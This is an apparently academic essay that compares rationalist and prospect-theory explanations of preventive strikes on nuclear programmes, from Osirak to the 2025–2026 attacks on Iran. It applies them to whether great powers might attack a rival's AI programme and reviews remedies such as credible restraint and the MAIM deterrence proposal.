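Advocates of preventive strikes often cite Osirak as a success. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. According to USC Dornsife, France had also pledged to shut the reactor down if it detected any attempt to use it for weapons.

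The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed scientists from the Iraqi programme and called Iraq's pursuit of a weapons capability before the raid "both directionless and disorganized". In *Revisiting Osirak*, she argues that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was very inefficient, yet ten years after the attack Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

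*Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on Israeli decision-making, is more favourable to the raid. It concludes that the raid bought time and drew international attention to the danger, but that Israel could get these benefits only once, because later targets would be dispersed, hardened and harder to find.

These accounts overlap more than the debate suggests. The raid closed one route to a bomb and strengthened Iraq's motive to find another. Whether it succeeded depends on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor, which nobody can observe. The outcome is also hard to judge because the 1991 Gulf War stopped the covert programme. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, the raid might have led to an Iraqi bomb that inspectors did not expect.

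Of the 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, those in peacetime delayed the target's programme somewhat. Attacks during wars achieved less, because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful strikes came well before the target was close to having a bomb, when the legal case for attacking is weakest.

### China and North Korea

In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop China from getting nuclear weapons. American officials discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs and using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

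By September 1964 satellite photographs showed that a Chinese test site was almost ready. President Johnson's senior advisers still decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, and China tested one on 16 October. Fuhrmann attributes the decision partly to the harmful military consequences the advisers expected from a strike. A strike might also have hit the wrong plant, because American intelligence expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium made elsewhere.

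The North Korean crisis began when IAEA inspectors found irregularities in the country's nuclear records and North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the complex at Yongbyon, which South Korean officials had thought about attacking as early as 1991. The defence secretary, William Perry, later wrote that the administration was "prepared to risk a war to stop it". Military planners expected such a war to cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months.

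The United States and North Korea settled instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor in return for help with civilian power stations. This was a bargain over military power, since North Korea gave up part of its capacity to build weapons. Such bargains are usually vulnerable to cheating. North Korea secretly worked on uranium enrichment, and the deal collapsed in 2002.

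In both cases the state was closer to having a bomb than Iraq or Syria had been, and the United States held back. That fits the prediction that leaders who think as prospect theory describes are slower to strike an imminent threat. But the likely consequences of attacking were also much worse, and a risk-neutral leader would have considered them too.

### The data on attacks

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found three conditions that make this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state with the programme, and divergent foreign policy interests.

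In Fuhrmann's survey, which runs to 2007, every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although several democracies also built or considered building the bomb. Israel left Algeria's programme alone, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. At least six states considered a strike but held back: Egypt, India, Pakistan, South Korea, the Soviet Union and the United States. India came closest when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute.

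Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deters states from attacking. This is surprising because Fuhrmann's case histories suggest that the United States decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and that India decided against attacking Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation. The data group strikes with plans for strikes, which may explain the difference. A state may make plans because it feels threatened, then abandon them because of the likely consequences. If so, the consequences would matter mainly at the last step. There have probably been too few attacks for statistics to settle this.

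In *Unfair Fights*, Schub (2017) used rivals' pursuit of nuclear weapons to test which balance of power is most dangerous. He found that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant state faces a weak but rising one, and not especially likely as the two approach equality. Israel's two raids fit this finding well. An attacker facing a weak opponent is likely to win and has little to fear from retaliation, so striking carries little risk even if the opponent's bomb is years away.

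### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Iran's programme was harder to attack than Iraq's or Syria's because it had several important sites, including an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain at Fordow. A 2015 agreement had limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent needed for a weapon. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 although Iran was complying, and Iran later began enriching to 60 percent.

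Attacking Iran then became much less dangerous for Israel. In September 2024 Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets had been Iran's main threat of retaliation. In October Israeli aircraft destroyed much of Iran's air defence, and in December Assad, an Iranian ally, fell from power. That month Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*, judged that Israel might have the advantage but cited Osirak as a warning about miscalculation.

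On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection agreement. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the agency planned to inspect on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating, and attacked nuclear sites, military bases, commanders and scientists. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the bombing made the inspection impossible. On 22 June American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire took effect two days later. Iranian missiles had killed about 30 people in Israel, and Iran reported more than 1,000 dead.

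Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said on the first day that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could produce a weapon within a year, perhaps within months. In March the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Both claims could be true, since a state can be close to a bomb without having decided to make one, but they imply very different values of *q*.

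The timing of Netanyahu's order is better evidence than his estimate of Iran's progress. He said he gave the order in November 2024, soon after Nasrallah's death, and first planned the attack for April 2025. This suggests that the decision followed the fall in the harm Israel could expect from a war. But Iran's losses could also have raised *q*, because its leaders could no longer rely on Hezbollah to deter Israel and may therefore have wanted a bomb more.

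### From the ceasefire to December 2026

Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay to the nuclear programme at a few months, and the Pentagon's spokesman later said one to two years. Nobody outside Iran could check these claims, because Iran stopped inspectors from returning to the bombed sites. In September 2025 the United Nations restored its sanctions on Iran.

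American and Iranian negotiators met again in February 2026, while the United States assembled its largest force in the region since 2003. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and Trump announced "major combat operations" (Brennan 2026, *No negotiations ongoing with the US, Iranian official says*). The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The war was much wider than the previous year's, and the administration gave several reasons for it, including Iran's nuclear programme, regime change and the killing of protesters in January.

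Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. Indirect talks in Doha finished on 1 July with no progress on nuclear issues, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The ceasefire broke down a week later over attacks on shipping, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes in August.

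The IAEA could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to its confidential report of 13 November, described in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. It also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether the plant held nuclear material. Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán a permitir el* (2026) reports that the uranium would have been enough for up to about ten weapons. In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had mentioned a "widespread impression" that it was still near Isfahan.

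The agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in twenty years. Iran answered that inspections could not resume while the American president kept threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported on 19 November that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were demanding access.

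On 1 December a Qatari official said that mediators were still trying to revive the talks (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). Iran was still trying to control the strait, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. According to BOL News' *UN chief says US attack on Iran was a miscalculation*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the same day that a deal was achievable, while Trump said he was no longer seeking one. By November the Pentagon put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion.

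### Testing the theories

| Case | How near the bomb looked | Expected cost of striking | Targets | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Years away, though the reactor was about to start | Low | One reactor | Israel struck |
| Syria, 2007 | Years away, with a reactor not yet operating | Low | One reactor | Israel struck |
| China, 1963–64 | Months away by September 1964 | High | Several sites, poorly understood | The United States held back |
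| North Korea, 1994 | Possibly enough plutonium for one or two bombs | Very high | One main complex | The United States made a deal |
| Iran, June 2025 | Disputed | Much lower than a year before | Several sites, one deep underground | Israel and the United States struck |
| Iran, February 2026 | Unknown without inspections | Apparently low to those who decided | Partly unknown | Israel and the United States went to war |

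How close a programme was to a bomb explains little by itself. The attackers struck two programmes that were years from a bomb and spared two that were close. The expected losses from attacking fit all six decisions better, but six cases are too few to prove much, and the attacker was not the same state in every case. Israel is a small country that has fought wars with Iraq, Syria and Iran's allies, and it had more to lose from a hostile bomb than the United States did.

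Begin and Netanyahu both described that loss as a matter of survival. A loss-averse leader who measures outcomes against Israel's present safety might say this, but so might one who had calculated that an enemy bomb would be catastrophic, so the size of the feared loss does not show which explanation is right. Tamir Pardo, then head of the Mossad, questioned the estimate in 2011, arguing that a nuclear-armed Iran would not necessarily threaten Israel's existence. Fuhrmann also reports that, in more than 200 coercive threats between 1918 and 2001, nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to get their way. This is a reason to doubt fears of blackmail, but it does not address Begin's fear that Saddam would use the bomb.

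The early strikes on programmes that posed only a remote threat fit prospect theory's prediction for a leader who overweights small probabilities. But a risk-neutral leader also had a reason to strike early, because both reactors were single targets that would have been harder to attack once they were running. Loss aversion would be the better explanation if records showed that an Israeli government struck such a programme despite estimating that waiting was the better option. No such record is public, and the deliberations of 2025 and 2026 are known mostly from officials' statements.

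Confidence in a quick result matters most for the February 2026 attack. Israel and the United States had just fought Iran for twelve days with little harm to themselves, and may have expected the same again. Guterres called the attack a "clear miscalculation" only afterwards, so his judgment could be hindsight. But Fuhrmann had warned more than a decade earlier that Iran might close the strait if attacked, and Gulf governments warned before the war that escalation could severely harm the region. The decision makers therefore had reason to doubt that the war would go as easily as the last one, though they may have known the risk and accepted it. Iran had also held back in 2025, when the attack was limited. Once its enemies had killed its leader and called for a new regime, it had much less to gain from restraint.

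The commitment problem best explains why the first strikes did not settle the dispute. Iran had limited its programme under the 2015 agreement, which the United States later abandoned. Israel and then the United States attacked during negotiations in 2025, and both did so again in 2026. Iranian leaders therefore had little reason to believe that concessions would protect them. They kept inspectors out, which left Israel and the United States to act on suspicion, the situation that Debs and Monteiro consider dangerous.

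No state has carried out a comparable strike against another great power's arsenal. Some American officials called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities during their 1969 border conflict, five years after China's first nuclear test, but neither state went ahead. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War, when Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, but the missiles missed by a wide margin and the United States was already bombing Iraq.

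## What each theory predicts for a great power expecting permanent AI inferiority

Great powers have considered bombing each other's weapons programmes but have not done it. AI might change that if one of them believed a rival was about to gain a permanent lead. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises such a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field. They conclude that states will use cyberattacks, and perhaps missiles, to stop a rival from racing towards it.

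In the province example, a war now loses 90 on average compared with keeping the whole province for both periods. A risk-neutral leader fights only if he expects the rival's lead to take more than 90 of next period's 100. A leader who measures losses from 200 fights if he expects it to take more than about 83. Neither fights if he expects to lose only half of next period's yield. The prediction therefore depends mostly on whether leaders think an AI lead would be decisive, meaning large enough to let one state dominate its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.

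### Whether an AI lead would be decisive

The argument that AI inferiority would be permanent starts with AI systems that do AI research. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this possible "intelligence explosion" and the fears that superintelligent AI might find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, whom the paper cites, argue that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating, partly because it could lead to war between great powers.

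In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon doubts that AI will cause a power shift of this size. He argues that a disarming first strike would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile missiles, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, so even with a very capable AI, the attacker could not tell how likely the strike was to succeed. The target could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move its missile submarines into a large lake.

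Even perfect missile defence would not fully protect a state from nuclear attack, because a rival could smuggle warheads into its cities. Fearon uses North Korea to show what a small arsenal achieves. It has 7 percent of the US population and a minuscule economy, yet it is quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional wars to wrestling matches and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can prevail. He does expect AI to help states take or hold marginal territory, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could matter.

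If Fearon is right, a state that falls permanently behind in AI loses much less than 83 of next period's 100, and neither theory predicts war. But his argument is more convincing about the state's survival than about its bargaining power. By his account, a nuclear-armed state fought the Kuwait war to stop a rival from gaining bargaining power over it. The expected losses from that war were low enough to make it worth fighting because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both do.

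Fearon is sceptical about superintelligence in general and doubts the value of defining something that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Their objection is fair, but it does not identify a way round his countermeasures. A leader who takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously still has to guess how likely it is.

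Even a large AI lead may not last. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones close together. They add that a state with a temporary lead would not know how large or durable it was, and so would have less reason to try to remake the international order. Other analysts think that espionage would erase any advantage. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might sometimes fail.

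### What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

A state could start a war over AI even if its beliefs about AI were wrong. Karl Mueller, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for deterrence than how close it is or what it can do. He writes that AGI's advocates raise hopes of overwhelming offensive power, invulnerability to nuclear attack, explosive economic growth and the ability to manipulate an adversary's political system.

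American leaders often talk as though a lead in AI would be decisive. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* describes official strategy as assuming a decisive race with Beijing. Yet Rendall and colleagues point out that the administration has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the loser of the race to be helpless would have little reason to relax these controls.

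Analysts in Washington disagree as well. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's existence, given US nuclear deterrence. CNAS recommends that officials rehearse deciding whether and how to block a Chinese AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China builds it first, which makes sense only if the United States could still catch up.

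The evidence suggests that Beijing is less alarmed. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. According to Mueller, China might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies build AGI first and then using it more effectively. In that case, an attack would destroy work that China hoped to copy, so Chinese intelligence services would concentrate on stealing it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

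This evidence is limited because leaders who feared permanent inferiority would have good reason to hide it. Mueller raises his suggestion as a possibility, and he also thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat might become as desperate as Japan's were in 1941. But by December 2026 neither government had publicly shown that it considered permanent inferiority likely. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

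### When the decline looks steep and certain

If leaders do become convinced, the theories mostly agree. Under the steep decline, peace gives the state 100, and a war is worth 120 minus its cost. A risk-neutral leader fights if the war costs less than 20, and a leader who measures losses from 200 fights if it costs less than about 26. Both would fight the war in the original example, which costs 10, and neither would fight one that destroyed something worth as much as the province.

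War between nuclear powers might stay conventional, so the leader has to judge the risk of nuclear retaliation. Suppose that retaliation would leave the state 2,000 below its present position, ten times what the province is worth over both periods, and that the war otherwise costs 10, as before.

| Leader facing the steep decline | Highest cost of war he accepts | Highest chance of nuclear retaliation he accepts |
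|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 20 | 0.5% |
| Measures losses from 200, actual probabilities | 26 | 1.2% |
| Measures losses from 200, weighted probabilities | 27 | 0.2% |

The risk-seeking leader accepts somewhat heavier losses in a war. But when the calculation includes Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights, he is the more cautious of the two about nuclear retaliation, because he gives too much weight to a small chance of catastrophe. The exact figures mean little, since they come from experiments with modest sums of money, but they show that loss aversion doesn't necessarily make a leader more willing to attack a nuclear power. Before attacking, either leader would need to be almost certain that the rival would not use its nuclear weapons.

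This changes if leaders fear for the state's existence, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect. Copeland's leaders then compare the chances of survival. Suppose they see a 0.3 chance that the rival would use its AI to destroy their state, and a 0.1 chance that attacking now would bring nuclear destruction. If the attack had an even chance of removing the danger, the state's chance of survival would be

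0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.765,

compared with 0.7 if it waited. Copeland's leaders would attack. They would hold back if the attack had less than about a one in four chance of ending the danger. They would also hold back, however effective the attack, if it was at least as likely to destroy their state as the rival's AI was. So leaders who trust their nuclear deterrent have no reason to attack, and leaders who think AI will disable it might.

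There are reasons to think an attack would fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

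Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over a harmless-looking activity. But they cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think leaders would be most likely to do so again if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because American aircraft had photographed the missile sites in Cuba and Kennedy still chose a blockade over an air strike. Copeland expects this kind of crisis when a leader accepts some risk of unintended war to stop a decline. Satellite photographs of a data centre would not show what the AI inside it can do.

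### When the lag is moderate, uncertain or reversible

The theories differ more when inferiority is only a possibility. If the expected lag is moderate, as in the mild decline example, a leader who measures losses from a reference point of 200 may go to war when a risk-neutral leader would not. A slightly better offer would satisfy both.

Uncertainty can reverse the comparison. Suppose the state will either suffer the steep decline or catch up before the rival can use its lead, in which case it keeps all 200. A risk-neutral leader fights if he puts the chance of decline above 90 percent. For a leader who measures outcomes from 200, the threshold is 85 percent if he uses the actual probabilities. If he uses weighted probabilities, it is 94 percent, because he overrates the small chance of catching up. A loss-averse leader might therefore keep hoping for a breakthrough of his own after a calculating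 one had chosen war.

As with strikes on nuclear programmes, this weighting makes him quicker to act against remote threats. The table shows the largest certain loss each leader would accept for an operation, such as sabotage, that was sure to prevent the steep decline.

| Chance that the rival gains a lasting, decisive lead | Risk-neutral leader | Leader who measures from 200, weighted probabilities |
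|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 8 |
| 25% | 25 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 41 |
| 90% | 90 | 75 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

A loss-averse government would therefore do more than a calculating one to disrupt a rival's AI programme, but only while a decisive lead still seemed unlikely. Judging by public statements, late 2026 is closer to the top of the table.

All of this assumes that leaders measure losses from a position they have not yet lost. The United States leads in frontier AI, so its leaders would probably see being overtaken by China as a loss. Trump has said that the country is leading and "will continue to do so", presenting continued leadership as normal. Chinese leaders are used to trailing in AI, so a continued American lead might not feel like a loss to them unless it threatened something else they counted on, such as their country's continued rise. Loss aversion therefore predicts more risk-taking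 from Washington than from Beijing for the same expected lag. Under rational calculation, leaders in either capital would consider only how much harm the lag would do.

### Trigger, timing, means and concessions

The table applies the main predictions to AI. It assumes that the loss-averse leader has not accepted inferiority.

| | Rational calculation | Loss aversion | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
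| Trigger | Evidence that the rival's lead will be large and lasting | A change that leaders see as losing what is theirs, even if the lag is moderate | Belief that an attack will be easy or stay secret |
| Timing | Just before the rival's breakthrough | Early sabotage against remote threats, or an attack after the breakthrough | Whenever an opportunity looks good |
| Means | The cheapest means likely to work | Sabotage that costs more than the expected benefit | Bolder means than the intelligence supports |
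| Concessions | Enough immediate help is sufficient, and promises count for little | More help, and its wording matters | An offer that matches the leader's inflated hopes |

The most revealing time for an attack would be after the rival already had AGI. A calculating state should attack earlier, while its odds are better, unless the breakthrough takes it by surprise, which is quite possible. CNAS describes four phases, from both states pursuing AGI to both having it, but warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. Mueller thinks outsiders would find progress hard to follow, whereas Vaynman and Volpe expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible because private companies make most of them. A late attack would be strong evidence for loss aversion only if records showed that the government had expected the breakthrough.

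Sarah Kreps, in the collection's opening paper, thinks a long, ambiguous period before AGI would be the main danger, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Both theories partly support her view, because leaders who cannot see what a rival is doing may act on suspicion, and loss-averse leaders exaggerate small chances of disaster. But a fast race would give a lagging state less time to catch up, which would make its decline look more certain. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger.

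A state has many options short of war, and Mueller mentions cyberattacks, sabotage, threats against researchers, assassination and missile strikes. He notes that if a state would lose almost nothing by attacking, it has little reason not to try, even when the attack will probably fail. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes a CNAS report that ranks sabotage and cyberattack ahead of missile strikes because they "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". An overconfident leader could easily assume that there would be no such retaliation.

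*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the idea of strikes a fantasy, noted that the United States and China are both nuclear powers, and warned against treating supercomputers and power grids as strategic threats. The commentary doesn't establish what China would do after a cyberattack, but it gives American planners a reason not to assume that China would see sabotage as a minor matter.

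A lagging state could also gamble on its own AI programme. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A loss-averse leader who saw anything short of first place as a loss might take that risk even if a slower programme were worth more on average. A calculating leader might also take it if he thought second place would be nearly as bad as losing control.

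Fear of falling behind in AI could also contribute to a war over something else. Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Leaders would then have several motives, and a historian would need internal records to find out how much AI had mattered.

Concessions would test the theories better. Under the steep decline, a risk-neutral leader keeps the peace if the rival hands over something worth 10 immediately, while the leader who measures losses from 200 wants about 17. Chips that the rival has already delivered would count towards either amount, but a promise to share the benefits of AGI later would run into the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments, which could solve the problem, but the rival would need that help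 before it had AGI. If it could bind itself in time, a promise of 10 would satisfy the risk-neutral leader, so a war after such an offer would point towards one of the psychological explanations.

### Attacks to prevent a monopoly or to preserve one

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive war over AGI and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks generally. The newsletter Import AI draws the practical lesson that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

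Both theories can explain the difference between the two kinds of attack. On Jervis's argument, a state with a monopoly on AGI should run greater risks to keep it because it already has something to lose. A calculating state would also run greater risks, because AGI would improve its chances in a war. Suppose that the monopoly raises the state's chance of victory to 0.9, and that the chance will fall to 0.5 when its rival also has AGI. A war that costs 10 is then worth 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170, against 100 + 40 = 140 for peace. The state prefers war by 30, three times the margin of the state facing the steep decline.

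| Purpose of the attack | Highest cost of war, risk-neutral leader | Highest cost of war, leader who measures losses from 200 |
|---|---|---|
| To prevent a rival's monopoly (chance falls from 0.6 to 0.1) | 20 | 26 |
| To preserve one's own (chance falls from 0.9 to 0.5) | 40 | 42 |

The better odds raise the value of war by 60 and the value of peace by only 40, which doubles the cost that a risk-neutral leader accepts. The attitude to losses adds only about 2. Rational calculation therefore explains the finding without psychology. It also fits Schub's evidence on dominant states and their weak but rising rivals. Burdette and Demelash cite Fearon, Levy, Debs and Monteiro, and Bas and Coe, so their conclusion unsurprisingly agrees with rationalist models. Their conclusion is a judgment about scenarios that nobody can yet compare with a record of attacks.

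The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949 and ended without an attack on the Soviet Union. This is more than a small exception to either theory, because American leaders had both a large temporary advantage and something to lose. A state with a monopoly on AGI would have one more reason for restraint, because its rival would already have nuclear weapons. Even a state that accepted a cost of 40 would have to believe that its AI could stop those weapons from reaching it, and Fearon argues that no AI could give it that confidence.

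## What each theory recommends for preventing an AI crisis

How to stop a great power from attacking a rival's AI programme depends on why that power's leaders would attack. A measure that removes one cause can make another worse.

| Cause of the attack | Remedies | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment problem | Verification, benefits delivered in advance, a smaller or slower shift, credible restraint | Verification may confirm that the decline is steep |
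| Loss aversion | Leaving the rival what it already has, time to adjust, settlements worded as keeping something | Leaders may fight now because they expect their successors to settle for too little |
| Overconfidence | Better estimates of success and escalation | Accurate estimates may still favour war |

### Making restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They argue that restraint would serve American interests because a preventive war with a near-equal rival would do the United States severe harm even if it won. They also point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

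They describe two obstacles. The "power shift problem" is that a penalty large enough to bind the United States today may be trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. In the province example, the rising state's promise of 10 becomes believable if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 10, but the penalty must still be that large next period, when the rising state is tempted to break its word. The "type shift problem" is that intentions change. A president who sincerely wants restraint may have a successor who does not, or may want more himself once he has overwhelming power. Most bargaining models assume that a state's aims stay fixed, so they understate the difficulty.

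Governments often try to bind themselves with public pledges, because voters or other states may punish them for breaking their word. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a broken promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other states could punish the United States only if they still had leverage over it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to exploit its lead. Their suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for AI models' behaviour and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. A foreclosure guarantee resembles the decision of the rising state in the bargaining model to hold back its own growth, and does not require the rival to trust anyone's intentions.

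Restraint can prevent war without fully convincing an adversary. An adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one aggressively. A leader who thinks each of these is 90 percent likely, given the ones before it, puts the chance of all three at about 73 percent, below the 90 percent at which a risk-neutral leader would fight over the steep decline. A leader who thinks survival is at stake needs more reassurance. In the earlier example of an attack with an even chance of ending the danger and a 10 percent chance of nuclear destruction, leaders attack if they put the chance that the rival will destroy their state above about 18 percent. Restraint that lowered their estimate from 30 to 15 percent would prevent the attack.

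### Leaving the rival something to keep

If leaders would attack to avoid a loss, a rival can help most by giving them time to accept decline. In the province example, a leader who has accepted decline keeps the peace, so a slow change should be safer than a sudden one. The wording of a settlement also matters, because leaders of a lagging state should find an agreement easier to accept if they see it as preserving their present access to foreign chips than if they see the same terms as a ceiling on their progress.

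This advice can backfire with a leader who looks ahead. As in the earlier bargaining example, he may fight now because he expects that a government used to a small share will settle for even less. Giving the weaker state time to adjust therefore works best when it receives its benefits at the start, before its expectations fall.

### Better estimates of success and escalation

*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) examines four biases that could lead a nuclear-armed leader to misjudge a crisis. The first is overconfidence. The second is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take and what it will cost, as the Bush administration did in Iraq. The third is the illusion of validity, which is trust in a judgment because the evidence seems to fit together. The fourth is the prominence effect, in which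 one goal, such as national security, outweighs everything else.

People learn to judge odds by making frequent predictions and getting quick feedback, which is why weather forecasters are good at predicting tomorrow's rain. Nobody has had that kind of practice with sabotaging a great power's data centres. War games could provide some, but only to the extent that their designers correctly guess how the rival would respond. McDermott also warns that people under time pressure rely on feelings over analysis, and that AI systems built on human input often magnify human biases. An AI adviser might therefore repeat a leader's mistakes.

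McDermott is mainly concerned about leaders who face few institutional limits and choose advisers for loyalty. Better intelligence does little good if nobody dares to present it, so the remedy depends partly on officials who can safely disagree. Even then, correcting a leader's estimate reduces the risk of war only if the mistake had made war more attractive. A leader who learns that his country's decline is steeper than he thought has more reason to fight.

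### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to it. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after nuclear "mutual assured destruction". The sabotage could range from covertly degrading an AI system's training to physically attacking data centres. They think the conditions for such deterrence already exist, and they recommend clearly communicating the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities, and making them transparent enough for rivals to see what is happening inside.

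If the threat of sabotage works, neither state gains a decisive lead that it could exploit, so the commitment problem shrinks. A state that attacks first should expect sabotage in return, which raises the cost of war. Under the steep decline, raising that cost from 10 to 23 would deter a risk-neutral leader, who would accept a cost of up to 20, but not one who measures losses from 200, who would accept up to about 26. A state that has fallen far behind has less to lose from sabotage of its own AI programme, so the threat is weakest against the state with the strongest motive to attack.

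Loss aversion also affects the state in the lead. If American leaders regard first place as theirs, slowing down under a Chinese threat would mean giving something up, and Levy expects states to resist demands to do that more strongly than demands to forgo a gain.

RAND researcher Michael Mazarr raises other objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike, so the threat would give both states a reason to race faster. Both would also watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" for a danger point that nobody can define. Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence worked because neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM is enforced by striking first.

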